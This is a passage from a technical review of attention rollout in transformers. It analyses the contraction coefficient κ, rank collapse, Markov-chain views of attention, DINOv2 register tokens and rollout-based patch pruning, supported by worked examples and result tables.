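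In the example, the rows for outputs 1 and 2 differ by 0.285, 0.42 and 0.135. These differences add up to 0.84, and κ is half of that, 0.42. Outputs 2 and 3 are equally far apart. Without the residual term, the largest differences are 0.04, 0.08 and 0.04, and κ is 0.08.

κ also limits how much of the gap between values can survive a multiplication. The layer matrices in the example have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.7, and the gap shrank by exactly these factors. For any two layers,

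$$\kappa(M^{(2)}M^{(1)}) \le \kappa(M^{(2)})\,\kappa(M^{(1)})$$

In the example both sides are 0.42, but *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* notes that the coefficient of a product is usually much smaller than the product of the coefficients.

### The rank-one theorem

Biccari and colleagues use κ to show when one row can stand in for all of them. With v as the column profile (the mean of the rows) and n as the number of tokens, their theorem is

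$$\kappa(R) \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j |R_{ij}-v_j| \;\le\; \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,\kappa(R)$$

If κ is small, every row of R is close to v, so R is close to the matrix whose rows all equal v, which has rank one.

The upper limit holds because v is the mean of the rows, so row i minus v is the mean of the n differences between row i and each row k. The difference between row i and itself is zero. In each of the others, the absolute values add up to at most 2κ, by the definition of κ. In the mean, they therefore add up to at most 2κ(n − 1)/n. For the lower limit, if every row is within a distance E of v, any two rows are at most 2E apart, so κ, which is half the largest distance between rows, is at most E.

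In the three-token example, output 2 is farthest from v, at 0.56. The upper limit is 4/3 × 0.42, which is also 0.56.

Biccari and colleagues claim no new mathematics, since the result follows from standard Markov chain theory. They use it to justify ranking the input variables by the column sums of R, because once the rows agree, a single profile describes all outputs. The CLS row and the column profile then give the same ranking.

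### Identical rows can be flat or peaked

A small κ means that the rows agree, but they can agree on an even spread over all inputs or on a single token. Three extreme cases show why κ has to be read together with the other metrics:

| | κ | Flow entropy | Output concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each output traces to its own token | 1 | 0 | 1/n |
| All outputs trace equally to all tokens | 0 | 1 | 1/n |
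| All outputs trace to the same token | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column has the same value for two of the three cases, so no single metric distinguishes all three. The decoder with two tokens approaches the last case. Its κ is 0.75^L, or 0.03 after 12 layers, and nearly all the weight is on the first token. A network without a mask can approach either of the last two cases, or anything in between.

When κ is close to 0, all rows have nearly the same entropy. Flow entropy and output concentration then both describe the shape of v, so they don't provide separate evidence about the network.

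### Contraction in the age predictor

The age predictor multiplies each variable's value by a learned vector of 64 numbers and adds a second learned vector to identify the variable. Each layer has four heads. Biccari and colleagues started with 75 variables and removed one from every pair with a correlation of at least 0.85, which left 72. They trained on data from 12,744 people and tested on 1,594 others. They tried nine depths between 3 and 20 layers and trained each model from three random seeds.

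The table gives κ for the average of R over the test set. It also gives R², the share of the variation in age that the model explains, which is unrelated to the matrix R.

| Layers | R² | κ | 2⁻ᴸ | κ divided by 2⁻ᴸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.694 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.687 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 0.692 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 0.686 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.689 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 1.6 |

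As depth increases from 3 to 20 layers, κ falls by a factor of more than 100,000, while the average error stays at about six years. We can't infer from this stable error whether the positions end up with the same mixture of inputs, because the model averages all positions before it predicts and could work well even if they did.

### How much of the fall comes from the one half

Rollout itself may produce much of this trend. At α = 1/2, Biccari and colleagues show that a layer matrix satisfies κ(M) ≤ (1 + κ(A))/2, and multiplying these limits over all layers gives

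$$\kappa(R) \le 2^{-L}\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(1+\kappa(A^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Suppose that within each layer every position attends in the same way, so every κ(A) is 0. Then only the residual connection keeps the rows apart. It preserves half of each difference per layer, so κ(R) is exactly 2⁻ᴸ, which is also the weight of the one route that never passes through attention.

Biccari and colleagues trace the factor 2⁻ᴸ to the residual averaging but do not compare it with their measurements. The last two columns of the table are therefore arithmetic, not results from their paper. At all nine depths, the measured κ is between 1.4 and 1.8 times 2⁻ᴸ. Each additional layer multiplies κ by 0.504 on average, almost exactly the weight of one half that rollout gives the residual connection.

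For the same attention patterns, the choice of attention share α largely determines how fast the rows appear to merge. If attention erased all differences at α = 0.2, roughly the share measured in BERT, κ would still be 0.012 after 20 layers, about 12,000 times as large as 2⁻²⁰.

The attention patterns still matter, because if every position attended only to itself, κ(A) would be 1 and the rows would never merge. The small ratios in the table suggest that, averaged over heads and people, attention did little to keep the rows apart. It also couldn't have merged them much faster in a single layer, since Biccari and colleagues prove that κ(M) is at least 0.493 for 72 tokens, for any attention matrix.

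They also stress that their bound doesn't prove that κ falls to zero. Softmax keeps every κ(A) below 1, but the values could approach 1 in later layers, and the product might then level off. If every κ(A) were at most 0.5, κ(R) would be at most 0.0032 after 20 layers.

Averaging the matrices over the test set can also lower the measured coefficients, because the coefficient of an average matrix can't exceed the average of the individual coefficients. The rows for an individual person may therefore differ more than the table suggests. Comparing the coefficients of trained and untrained networks would help separate the effect of training from that of the method, but Biccari and colleagues compared only the column profiles.

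### What training does to the profile

They measured how far v is from uniform by summing the absolute differences between its entries and 1/72. This distance was between 0.13 and 0.16 in trained models and about 0.018 in untrained ones, so training makes the profile less even.

The profile is still fairly even. At a distance of 0.15, moving 7.5% of the weight would make it uniform, and the effective number of inputs, 1/C, must then lie between 49 and 70 out of 72. A chart of the top six variables can easily make the differences look larger than they are.

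The distance for untrained models was the same to six decimal places, 0.018272, at every depth from 9 to 20 layers. The halving can explain this. If all positions in layer ℓ attend according to the same profile a⁽ℓ⁾, and u is the uniform profile, then

$$v = \tfrac12 a^{(1)} + \tfrac14 a^{(2)} + \tfrac18 a^{(3)} + \dots + 2^{-L}a^{(L)} + 2^{-L}u$$

The first layer contributes half of v, the first three together contribute 87.5%, and layer 10 contributes 0.1%. Adding layers on top of a deep network therefore barely changes v, as long as the lower layers start from the same random weights.

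Trained models don't meet this condition exactly, but their low κ suggests they come fairly close. A variable's rank in a 20-layer model may then mostly reflect the attention it gets in the first few layers. Something similar may have happened in the verb-number model, where the first layer's attention agreed with blank-out almost as well as rollout through all six layers did.

Models trained from different seeds gave similar but not identical rollout rankings, with an average rank correlation of about 0.65 to 0.80, depending on depth.

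### Agreement with gradient-based attributions

Biccari and colleagues compared the rollout ranking with one from GradientExplainer, a tool that approximates Shapley values by averaging the model's gradients relative to a set of reference examples. GradientExplainer's rankings were more stable across seeds than rollout's.

On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their top six variables, depending on depth, compared with about 8% for two random rankings of 72 variables. But over all 72 variables, the rank correlation was close to zero at every depth.

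These results are compatible, because six variables have little influence on a correlation over 72. If two methods agreed on which variables are in the top six but ordered those six and the rest at random, the correlation would average only 0.23. The near-zero values show that the two methods agree on little beyond the top of the list. Random variation between training runs can't explain all of the disagreement, since rollout's rankings match each other across seeds much better than they match GradientExplainer's.

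Biccari and colleagues also repeated parts of the study on 18 variables from a dataset they generated with ChatGPT. κ again fell with depth, and the two rankings had a moderate positive correlation at several depths. But neither dataset comes with known effects for each variable, so agreement or disagreement between the rankings doesn't show which method is right, an objection Neely and colleagues raised to rank correlations.

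A more direct test would shuffle one variable at a time among the people in the test set and record how much R² falls. Biccari and colleagues write that showing the ranking matters for prediction would require such interventions, and they present rollout only as a description of how attention spreads.

### Rank collapse in the network itself

R is a summary of attention weights, so its rows can become alike even if the network's own vectors don't. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied the vectors. They considered a transformer without residual connections or feed-forward networks and measured the distance r between its matrix of position vectors and the nearest matrix with identical rows. For one head per layer, they proved that

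$$r_{\ell+1} \le c\, r_\ell^{\,3}$$

where c depends on the size of the weights. With c = 1 and a starting distance of 0.5, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. Halving the distance at each layer would leave 0.0625 after three. For large starting distances the inequality guarantees nothing, but in their experiments the vectors also converged in many cases that the proof doesn't cover.

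This collapse is so fast because it reinforces itself. As the position vectors become more alike, so do their queries. The positions then attend in more similar ways, and the next layer makes their vectors even more alike. A product of fixed matrices has no such feedback, so rollout, which multiplies the recorded matrices, has none either.

Dong and colleagues tested BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. In all three models, the vectors quickly became identical when the residual connections were removed, but not when they were left in place. Feed-forward networks alone didn't seem to help, though Dong and colleagues caution that these networks were receiving inputs unlike any in their training.

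They also give a simple case where residual connections prevent collapse completely. If every value projection is zero, attention adds nothing and each position keeps its original vector through any number of layers. Rollout at α = 1/2 would still multiply the attention matrices, and with uniform attention κ would be 2⁻ᴸ even though no information moves between positions. A small κ therefore does not show that the network has collapsed. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* reports a nearly collapsed rollout for DINOv2-L, an image model that works well.

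Dong and colleagues also isolated routes of different lengths in small six-layer transformers trained on three tasks: memorising labels, sorting letters and finding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. Routes with a single attention step reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 respectively on their own, while long routes did little better than guessing. Rollout at α = 1/2, however, gives one-step routes only 9% of the weight in a six-layer model. Isolating routes may disadvantage the long ones, because the models weren't trained to use them alone, but Liang and colleagues' comparison of texts also favoured short routes.

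More recently, Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argued that residual connections generally prevent rank collapse without any help from the feed-forward network. He proves that, for almost every set of position vectors that doesn't already have full rank, adding the attention output increases the rank. But rank counts every nonzero difference, however tiny. Rollout itself provides an example. If attention erases all differences in each layer, then

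$$R = 2^{-L} I + (1-2^{-L})\,\mathbf{1}w^\top$$

for some profile w, where **1** is a column of ones. This matrix has full rank at any depth, yet after 20 layers its rows differ by only about one part in a million. A theorem about rank therefore doesn't rule out that the vectors become nearly identical for practical purposes.

Real networks can partially collapse. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 and in vision transformers, many but not all position vectors end up pointing in the same direction. Complete collapse is mainly a training problem. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) describes it as the key failure of deep models that normalise after the residual addition, as the 2017 transformer did, and examines 48-layer training runs in which it occurred.

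Experiments with small networks also suggest that the residual connection helps prevent rank collapse. In *Force without transmission* (2026), weakening this connection led to a collapse, and restoring it raised the rank again, but the prediction error did not return to that of a healthy network.

### Attention as a Markov chain

The theory behind κ comes from Markov chains, which describe a walker who moves at random between a fixed set of places. In rollout, the walker starts at output i, chooses a position in the layer below with the probabilities in row i of the last layer's matrix, and continues down one layer at a time. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the probability that this walker arrives at input token j. If κ is close to zero, where the walker arrives depends very little on where it started.

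In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to a single attention matrix. Their walker uses this matrix repeatedly until the probability of being at each token stops changing. They call these final probabilities TokenRank, after PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. As in PageRank, they can add a small chance of jumping to a random token to ensure that there is only one possible set of final probabilities.

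In the three-token example, the column means of the first attention matrix give token 2 a share of 0.667. Multiplying by the same matrix again raises the share to 0.733, then 0.747, and it settles at 0.75. Each multiplication shrinks the remaining distance to a fifth because the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue is 0.2. (The largest eigenvalue of a matrix whose rows sum to 1 is always 1.) The size of the second eigenvalue never exceeds κ, which is also 0.2 here. Rollout needs κ because it multiplies different matrices, and the second eigenvalue gives a comparable limit only when the same matrix is used repeatedly.

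Erel and colleagues point out that averaging A with the identity, as rollout does, leaves the final probabilities unchanged and only slows the approach to them. In the example, the second eigenvalue rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but token 2's final probability is still 0.75. This result doesn't carry over to rollout, because rollout uses a different matrix in each layer and stops after L steps. Changing α in rollout changes the column profile itself, as it did in the three-token example.

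To test TokenRank, Erel and colleagues masked the highest-ranked image patches in the first half of each model's layers and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. For vision transformers trained with labels, TokenRank scored 0.26, plain column sums 0.27 and random masking 0.79. For DINOv2, the scores were 0.64, 0.71 and 0.89. Most of the improvement over random masking therefore comes from the first step, the column sum, and further steps add less.

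Erel and colleagues also use the second eigenvalue to weight heads. A large value means that the walker tends to stay for a long time within groups of tokens that attend to one another, which they take as a sign of meaningful structure. In one head, the value was 0.44 for a real image and 0.16 for random pixels. But a head in which every token attends only to itself would have a second eigenvalue of 1, the maximum, although it moves nothing between tokens. The eigenvalue also doesn't measure how much the head writes.

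In a test of outlining objects in images, weighting the heads raised pixel accuracy only slightly, from 84.00% to 84.12%, according to the paper's supplement, *Attention Chains*. These results used two steps from the word for the object. A third step lowered accuracy to 79.25%, which the supplement attributes to the walk settling on tokens that matter for the image as a whole, usually in the background.

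## DINOv2: a nearly uniform map from a working model, and the tokens that carry flow

Rollout can make all rows alike while the model's own vectors stay distinct. This happens in DINOv2, an image model from Meta that learns from unlabeled pictures. Its users pass its final patch vectors to small models for tasks such as outlining objects. In *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, Przemysław Rola computed rollout at α = 1/2 for 512 photographs, keeping only the attention among the 256 image patches and rescaling each row to sum to 1. For the 24-layer DINOv2-L, the average of the 512 rollout matrices had a κ of 0.0022, which means that moving at most 0.22% of the weight in any patch's row would turn it into any other row.

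Biccari and colleagues' rank-one theorem then implies that all rows are close to one common profile. Rola does not report that profile, so it could be flat or peaked. The map is nearly uniform across outputs, but not necessarily across inputs.

### Patch vectors that stay different

If the model's vectors followed this matrix, every patch would end up with almost the same mixture of the picture, and a linear model that labels each patch from its vector would give nearly the same label everywhere. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this kind of linear model on the released DINOv2-L. On ADE20k, a collection of pictures with a class label for every pixel, the predicted and correct regions overlapped by 49.1% on average. On indoor scenes, the typical error in estimated depth was 0.38 metres. Neither result would be possible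 if the patches had become interchangeable.

Rola infers from such results that the vectors stay apart, but does not measure the distances between them. A linear model can magnify small differences, so the scores show that the patches remain distinguishable, but not how far apart their vectors are.

Averaging over pictures lowers κ, but it can't explain the whole effect. Rola also computed an upper limit on κ for each picture separately, and these limits averaged 0.065, so the rows are much alike even in the rollout of a typical single picture.

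### What could keep the patches apart

Part of the answer lies in the residual addition. Suppose attention adds the same vector a to every patch. The difference between two patches is then

$$(x_i + a) - (x_k + a) = x_i - x_k$$

so it survives unchanged through any number of layers. Rollout halves the difference each time because it takes an average where the model takes a sum. The patches do become more alike in relative terms if the shared part keeps growing, but the model has several ways to counter this.

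The value and output projections can change the sign of what attention adds. For example, if two patches have the values 4 and 2 and attention gives both of them the average, 3, rollout produces 3.5 and 2.5, a gap of 1. But if the projections multiply the average by −0.5, the layer subtracts 1.5 from each patch and produces 2.5 and 0.5. The gap is still 2, which is larger relative to the new values.

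The non-linear function in a feed-forward network can widen a small gap between inputs. For example, a unit might output 0 for inputs up to 0.5, and 100 times the excess over 0.5 for larger inputs. Inputs of 0.49 and 0.51 would then become 0 and 1.

The learned scale in normalisation can shrink the entries that patches share. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in nearly the same direction. Multiplying each first entry by 0.1 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

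DINOv2's learned factors can also reduce what attention adds. If the factor for an entry is 0.1 and the two branches are otherwise equally large, attention supplies 9% of that entry's sum, whereas standard rollout assumes 50%.

Rola's measurements don't show which of these parts matters most in DINOv2. But rollout leaves out or misestimates all of them, so its low κ is not evidence that the patch vectors have collapsed.

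### A bound built from single layers

The limit of 0.065 comes from Biccari and colleagues' bound on κ(R), which multiplies the values of (1 + κ(A))/2 for all layers. Rola asked when (1 + κ(A))/2 is a layer's exact coefficient and not just an upper limit. He proved that this is the case if and only if some pair of positions i and k, whose attention rows are as far apart as any two rows in the matrix, satisfies

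$$A_{ii} \ge A_{ki} \quad\text{and}\quad A_{kk} \ge A_{ik}$$

Each of the two positions must attend to itself at least as much as the other attends to it. Row i then has at least as much weight as row k in column i, and row k has at least as much as row i in column k. The residual connection adds weight to row i in column i and to row k in column k, so it widens the differences between the rows. If the condition fails, the added weight cancels part of those differences.

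Both layers of the earlier three-token example meet the condition. Their attention matrices have coefficients of 0.2 and 0.4, and their layer matrices have coefficients of exactly 0.6 and 0.7. The formula overestimates the coefficient for the swap head in the two-token image network, where each token attends only to the other. There κ(A) is 1, so the bound allows a layer coefficient of 1. But averaging the swap matrix with the identity gives a matrix with 0.5 in every entry, which has a coefficient of 0.

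Among image patches, the condition held for 24,566 of the 24,576 combinations of picture and layer in the three DINOv2 models. It held for 91% in DeiT-B and 64% in ViT-B/16, two image models trained with labels. It held for 11% to 44% in FT-Transformer, a model for tabular data, and for 24% to 30% of random matrices.

Almost every factor in DINOv2's bound is therefore exact, yet the bound is still far too large:

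| | Layers | Mean bound | κ of the average rollout | Bound divided by κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 12 | 0.44 | 0.093 | 5 |
| DINOv2-B | 12 | 0.36 | 0.075 | 5 |
| DINOv2-L | 24 | 0.065 | 0.0022 | 30 |

Some of the excess comes from averaging over pictures. The rest comes from multiplying the layers' coefficients, because each coefficient describes only the two most different rows in its own layer. Take three tokens at α = 1/2. In layer 1, positions 1 and 2 attend only to each other and position 3 attends to itself. In layer 2, positions 1 and 2 attend to themselves and position 3 divides its attention between them. The layer matrices and their product are

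$$M^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both layers meet the condition and have a coefficient of 1, so the bound is 1, but κ(R) is 0.5. Outputs 1 and 2 differ most in layer 2, because one draws on position 1 and the other on position 2. Layer 1 has already given those two positions the same content, so the difference disappears. No formula that uses only one coefficient per layer can account for this.

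The attention share α also affects the bound. If all 24 layers of DINOv2-L had the same coefficient, a bound of 0.065 at α = 1/2 would imply a κ(A) of about 0.78 in each layer. At α = 0.2, the same attention matrices would give a bound of about 0.35. Rola kept α at 1/2, so his figures don't show how much of the apparent collapse would disappear if α were measured.

DINOv2 also differs from the age predictor in how κ declines. In the age predictor, κ stayed within a factor of two of 2⁻ᴸ, so the assumed halving at each layer explained nearly all of the decline. For DINOv2-L, κ is about 37,000 times 2⁻²⁴, and each layer multiplies it by 0.78 on average instead of 0.5. DINOv2's patches evidently attend in much more varied ways than the age predictor's variables do.

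### Register tokens

When Rola left the special tokens in the matrices, the condition held in only 82% to 91% of cases for the three DINOv2 models. Besides CLS, these models have four register tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the picture.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) introduced registers for image models in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, after finding that about 2% of patches in the largest DINOv2 model had final vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches lay mostly in plain background areas, where neighbouring patches look alike. A linear model could identify a patch's position from its vector 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches, but only 22.8% of the time for long-vector patches. The long vectors were much better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given a single patch vector was right 79.1% of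 the time with a long one and 17.1% with an ordinary one.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model uses redundant patches to store information about the whole picture. To give it somewhere else to store this information, they added learned vectors, called registers, to the input and discarded their outputs at the end. The long patch vectors disappeared in models trained this way. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, but they settled on four. In their own training runs for DINOv2-L, registers raised the overlap on ADE20k from 46.6% to 47.9%.

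Registers make a rollout matrix harder to interpret. A register's input vector is the same for every picture, so weight traced back to that input carries no information about the picture, although the same position can hold a great deal of such information in later layers. The model discards the registers' final vectors, so a calculation of pass-through mass should give them no weight in its starting row.

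### The token that determines a layer's κ

Rola used a leave-one-out score to find which token determines the coefficient of a layer's attention matrix. For token i, the score is the amount by which κ falls if one ignores every pair of rows that includes row i:

$$\Delta_i = \kappa(A) - \tfrac12\max_{j,k\neq i}\sum_m |A_{jm}-A_{km}|$$

The matrix itself stays the same. Since κ depends on the most distant pair of rows, at most two tokens can have a score above zero.

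He averaged DINOv2's attention matrices over heads and pictures, with all tokens included, and then applied the score to them. A register or CLS token had the highest score in 6 of 12 layers in DINOv2-S, 7 of 12 in DINOv2-B and 13 of 24 in DINOv2-L. These tokens scored as high as 0.16. In layers where an ordinary patch came first, the typical score was about 0.001, so no single token matters for κ in those layers.

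It was usually the same register, with register 1 accounting for 8 of the 13 layers in DINOv2-L and register 4 for 5 of the 7 in DINOv2-B. These results were stable over five random samples of pictures. However, averaging over pictures may favour the special tokens, because a register has the same role in every picture, while a patch position can show sky in one and a face in another. The average therefore evens out the patches' unusual rows.

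This score identifies a different kind of key token from pass-through mass, which is the share of all outputs whose traced paths run through a position. In layer 2 of the earlier three-token example, rows 1 and 3 are identical and row 2 differs, so token 2 has a score of 0.4 and the others have 0. But position 3 has the largest pass-through mass after layer 1, at 0.40 compared with 0.33 for position 2.

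The leave-one-out score compares rows, so it is high for a token that collects information in an unusual way, and this can happen even if no other position attends to that token. Pass-through mass depends on columns and is high for a token from which other positions collect. If every position gives all its attention to one sink, that sink has a very large pass-through mass, but every leave-one-out score is 0 because all rows are equal.

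Neither measure shows what happens when the token is missing. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*, tested this at layer 8 of a small DINOv2 with four registers. They replaced registers one after another with their mean vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the model's new and original outputs, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Replacing one register lowered the similarity by about 0.01, and replacing a second brought the total drop to about 0.50.

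They don't say which register they replaced first. If it was one that often determines κ, its special place in the attention matrix had little effect on the output. The mean vector also preserves whatever a register does in the same way for every picture. The jump after they replaced the second register suggests that the registers can partly replace one another, which a score for single tokens can't detect.

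Varma and colleagues also compared registers with long-vector patches by removing features, which are directions in the vectors that a second network had learned to separate. Removing the five most active register features lowered the similarity by 48%, compared with 0.3% for the patches. The comparison is doubtful because they selected the longest 2.37% of patch vectors in a small DINOv2, while Darcet and colleagues found unusually long vectors only in the three largest sizes. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) also uses a percentile, the longest 2% in each model. A percentile cutoff always selects some patches, even in a model with no outliers.

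### High-norm tokens as bottlenecks

In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe long-vector patches as "bottlenecks for global information flow". They found two or three such patches per picture in CLIP ViT-L/14, an image model trained to match pictures with captions. The patches emerge in the middle layers and then receive much of the attention from all other positions, as sinks do in language models.

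Lu and colleagues didn't calculate any flow through these patches, and their other findings fit the word "bottleneck" poorly. When they masked the strongest sink, another patch developed a long vector and took its place, and the same happened when they masked that one, so paths through other patches were available. They also note that once a patch has become a sink, its value vector is much smaller than average. Rollout would give such a patch a large pass-through mass even though other positions receive little content from it.

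Replacing the sinks in the last layers with nearby ordinary patches improved CLIP's results on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The share of captions for which it ranked the right picture first rose from 35.3% to 37.5%. Lu and colleagues explain that the sinks take attention away from patches with useful content.

Jiang and colleagues found that the function of these patches is necessary but can be performed elsewhere. In a smaller CLIP model, fewer than ten units in a middle layer's feed-forward network consistently produced the long vectors, which then drew strong attention. Switching off the units they identified as responsible lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. When they moved the units' activity to an extra, untrained token, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Rollout includes the resulting attention but not the feed-forward networks that cause it.

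### Dropping patches with rollout

If rollout identifies patches that a model no longer needs, removing them should save time with little loss of accuracy. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *ASAP*, using a four-step method that needs no retraining.

1. While the model runs, multiply the layer matrices at α = 1/2 and stop once some patch's column sum passes a threshold, such as 7. The average column sum is 1.
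2. Take the patch with the largest entry in the CLS row as the sink.
3. Measure the distance between each patch's row and the sink's row, and divide the range of distances into bands, usually six.
4. Merge all patches in the band nearest the sink into one token. The remaining layers process this token and the other patches.

The method assumes that sinks lie in the background, so patches with similar rows are probably background too. The table shows ImageNet accuracy and speedup for three sizes of DeiT. ToMe merges patches with similar keys, and PPT switches between dropping and merging.

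| | DeiT-Base | DeiT-Small | DeiT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 81.80% | 79.80% | 72.20% |
| ASAP | 81.68%, +48% speed | 79.67%, +21% speed | 71.63%, +15% speed |
| ToMe | 80.68%, +38% speed | 79.10%, +28% speed | 71.15%, +18% speed |
| PPT | 80.30%, +13% speed | 79.24%, +20% speed | 71.58%, +10% speed |

ASAP kept the most accuracy at every model size, though its lead over PPT on DeiT-Tiny was negligible. It was the fastest on DeiT-Base, but ToMe was faster on the two smaller models.

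On DeiT-Base, using a single layer's attention matrix instead of the product lowered accuracy from 81.68% to 79.43%, with a similar saving in computation. The product therefore contains information that a single layer lacks and that helps separate background from objects. In a separate test, measuring distances from a random patch instead of the sink lowered accuracy to 77.64%.

It isn't the rollout matrix, however. The paper's formula puts the first layer leftmost:

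$$P = M^{(1)}M^{(2)}\cdots M^{(t)}$$

This order is the reverse of rollout's, so row i of P doesn't show which inputs reached position i. The reversed order may even help the method. If all positions in a layer have the same attention pattern, the most recent layer supplies half of the column profile of P, while in rollout the first layer supplies half. DeiT-Base reaches the threshold at layer 8. Under the same assumption, layer 8 would supply only 0.4% of the profile in a correctly ordered product, so a sink that had just appeared there would hardly show.

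Good pruning results therefore can't validate rollout as a measure of flow or determine the right attention share. Accuracy on DeiT-Base was highest for α between 0.5 and 0.6, but changing α also changes the layer at which merging begins, and so how many layers process the full set of patches.

If pruning leaves the answers unchanged, the later layers didn't need separate vectors for the merged patches. But as in other removal tests, a patch may be unnecessary only because its neighbours hold the same information. The merged token also keeps a weighted average of the patches, so pruning never removes their content entirely.

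The losses were larger where the merged patches contained details that couldn't be inferred from the rest of the picture. On the 10% of ImageNet pictures with the least background, accuracy fell by 0.56 points, compared with 0.14 overall. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to LLaVA-1.5, a language model that answers questions about pictures, and kept 128 of its 576 image tokens. Its score fell by 2.2 points on a set of 10,000 questions, but by 6.1 points on questions about text in the picture and 5.7 on questions about colour.

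Merging patches at layer 8 of 12 further limits the conclusions, because the patches have already had several layers to pass content to CLS and to one another. The merge tests how much the remaining layers depend on those positions, which is closer to pass-through mass than to the share of an output traced to an input patch. It is an indirect test even of pass-through mass, because ASAP ranks patches by their distance from the sink's row, not by how much flow they carry. A direct test would remove patches in order of pass-through mass, remove the same number at random at the same layer, and compare the changes in the prediction.
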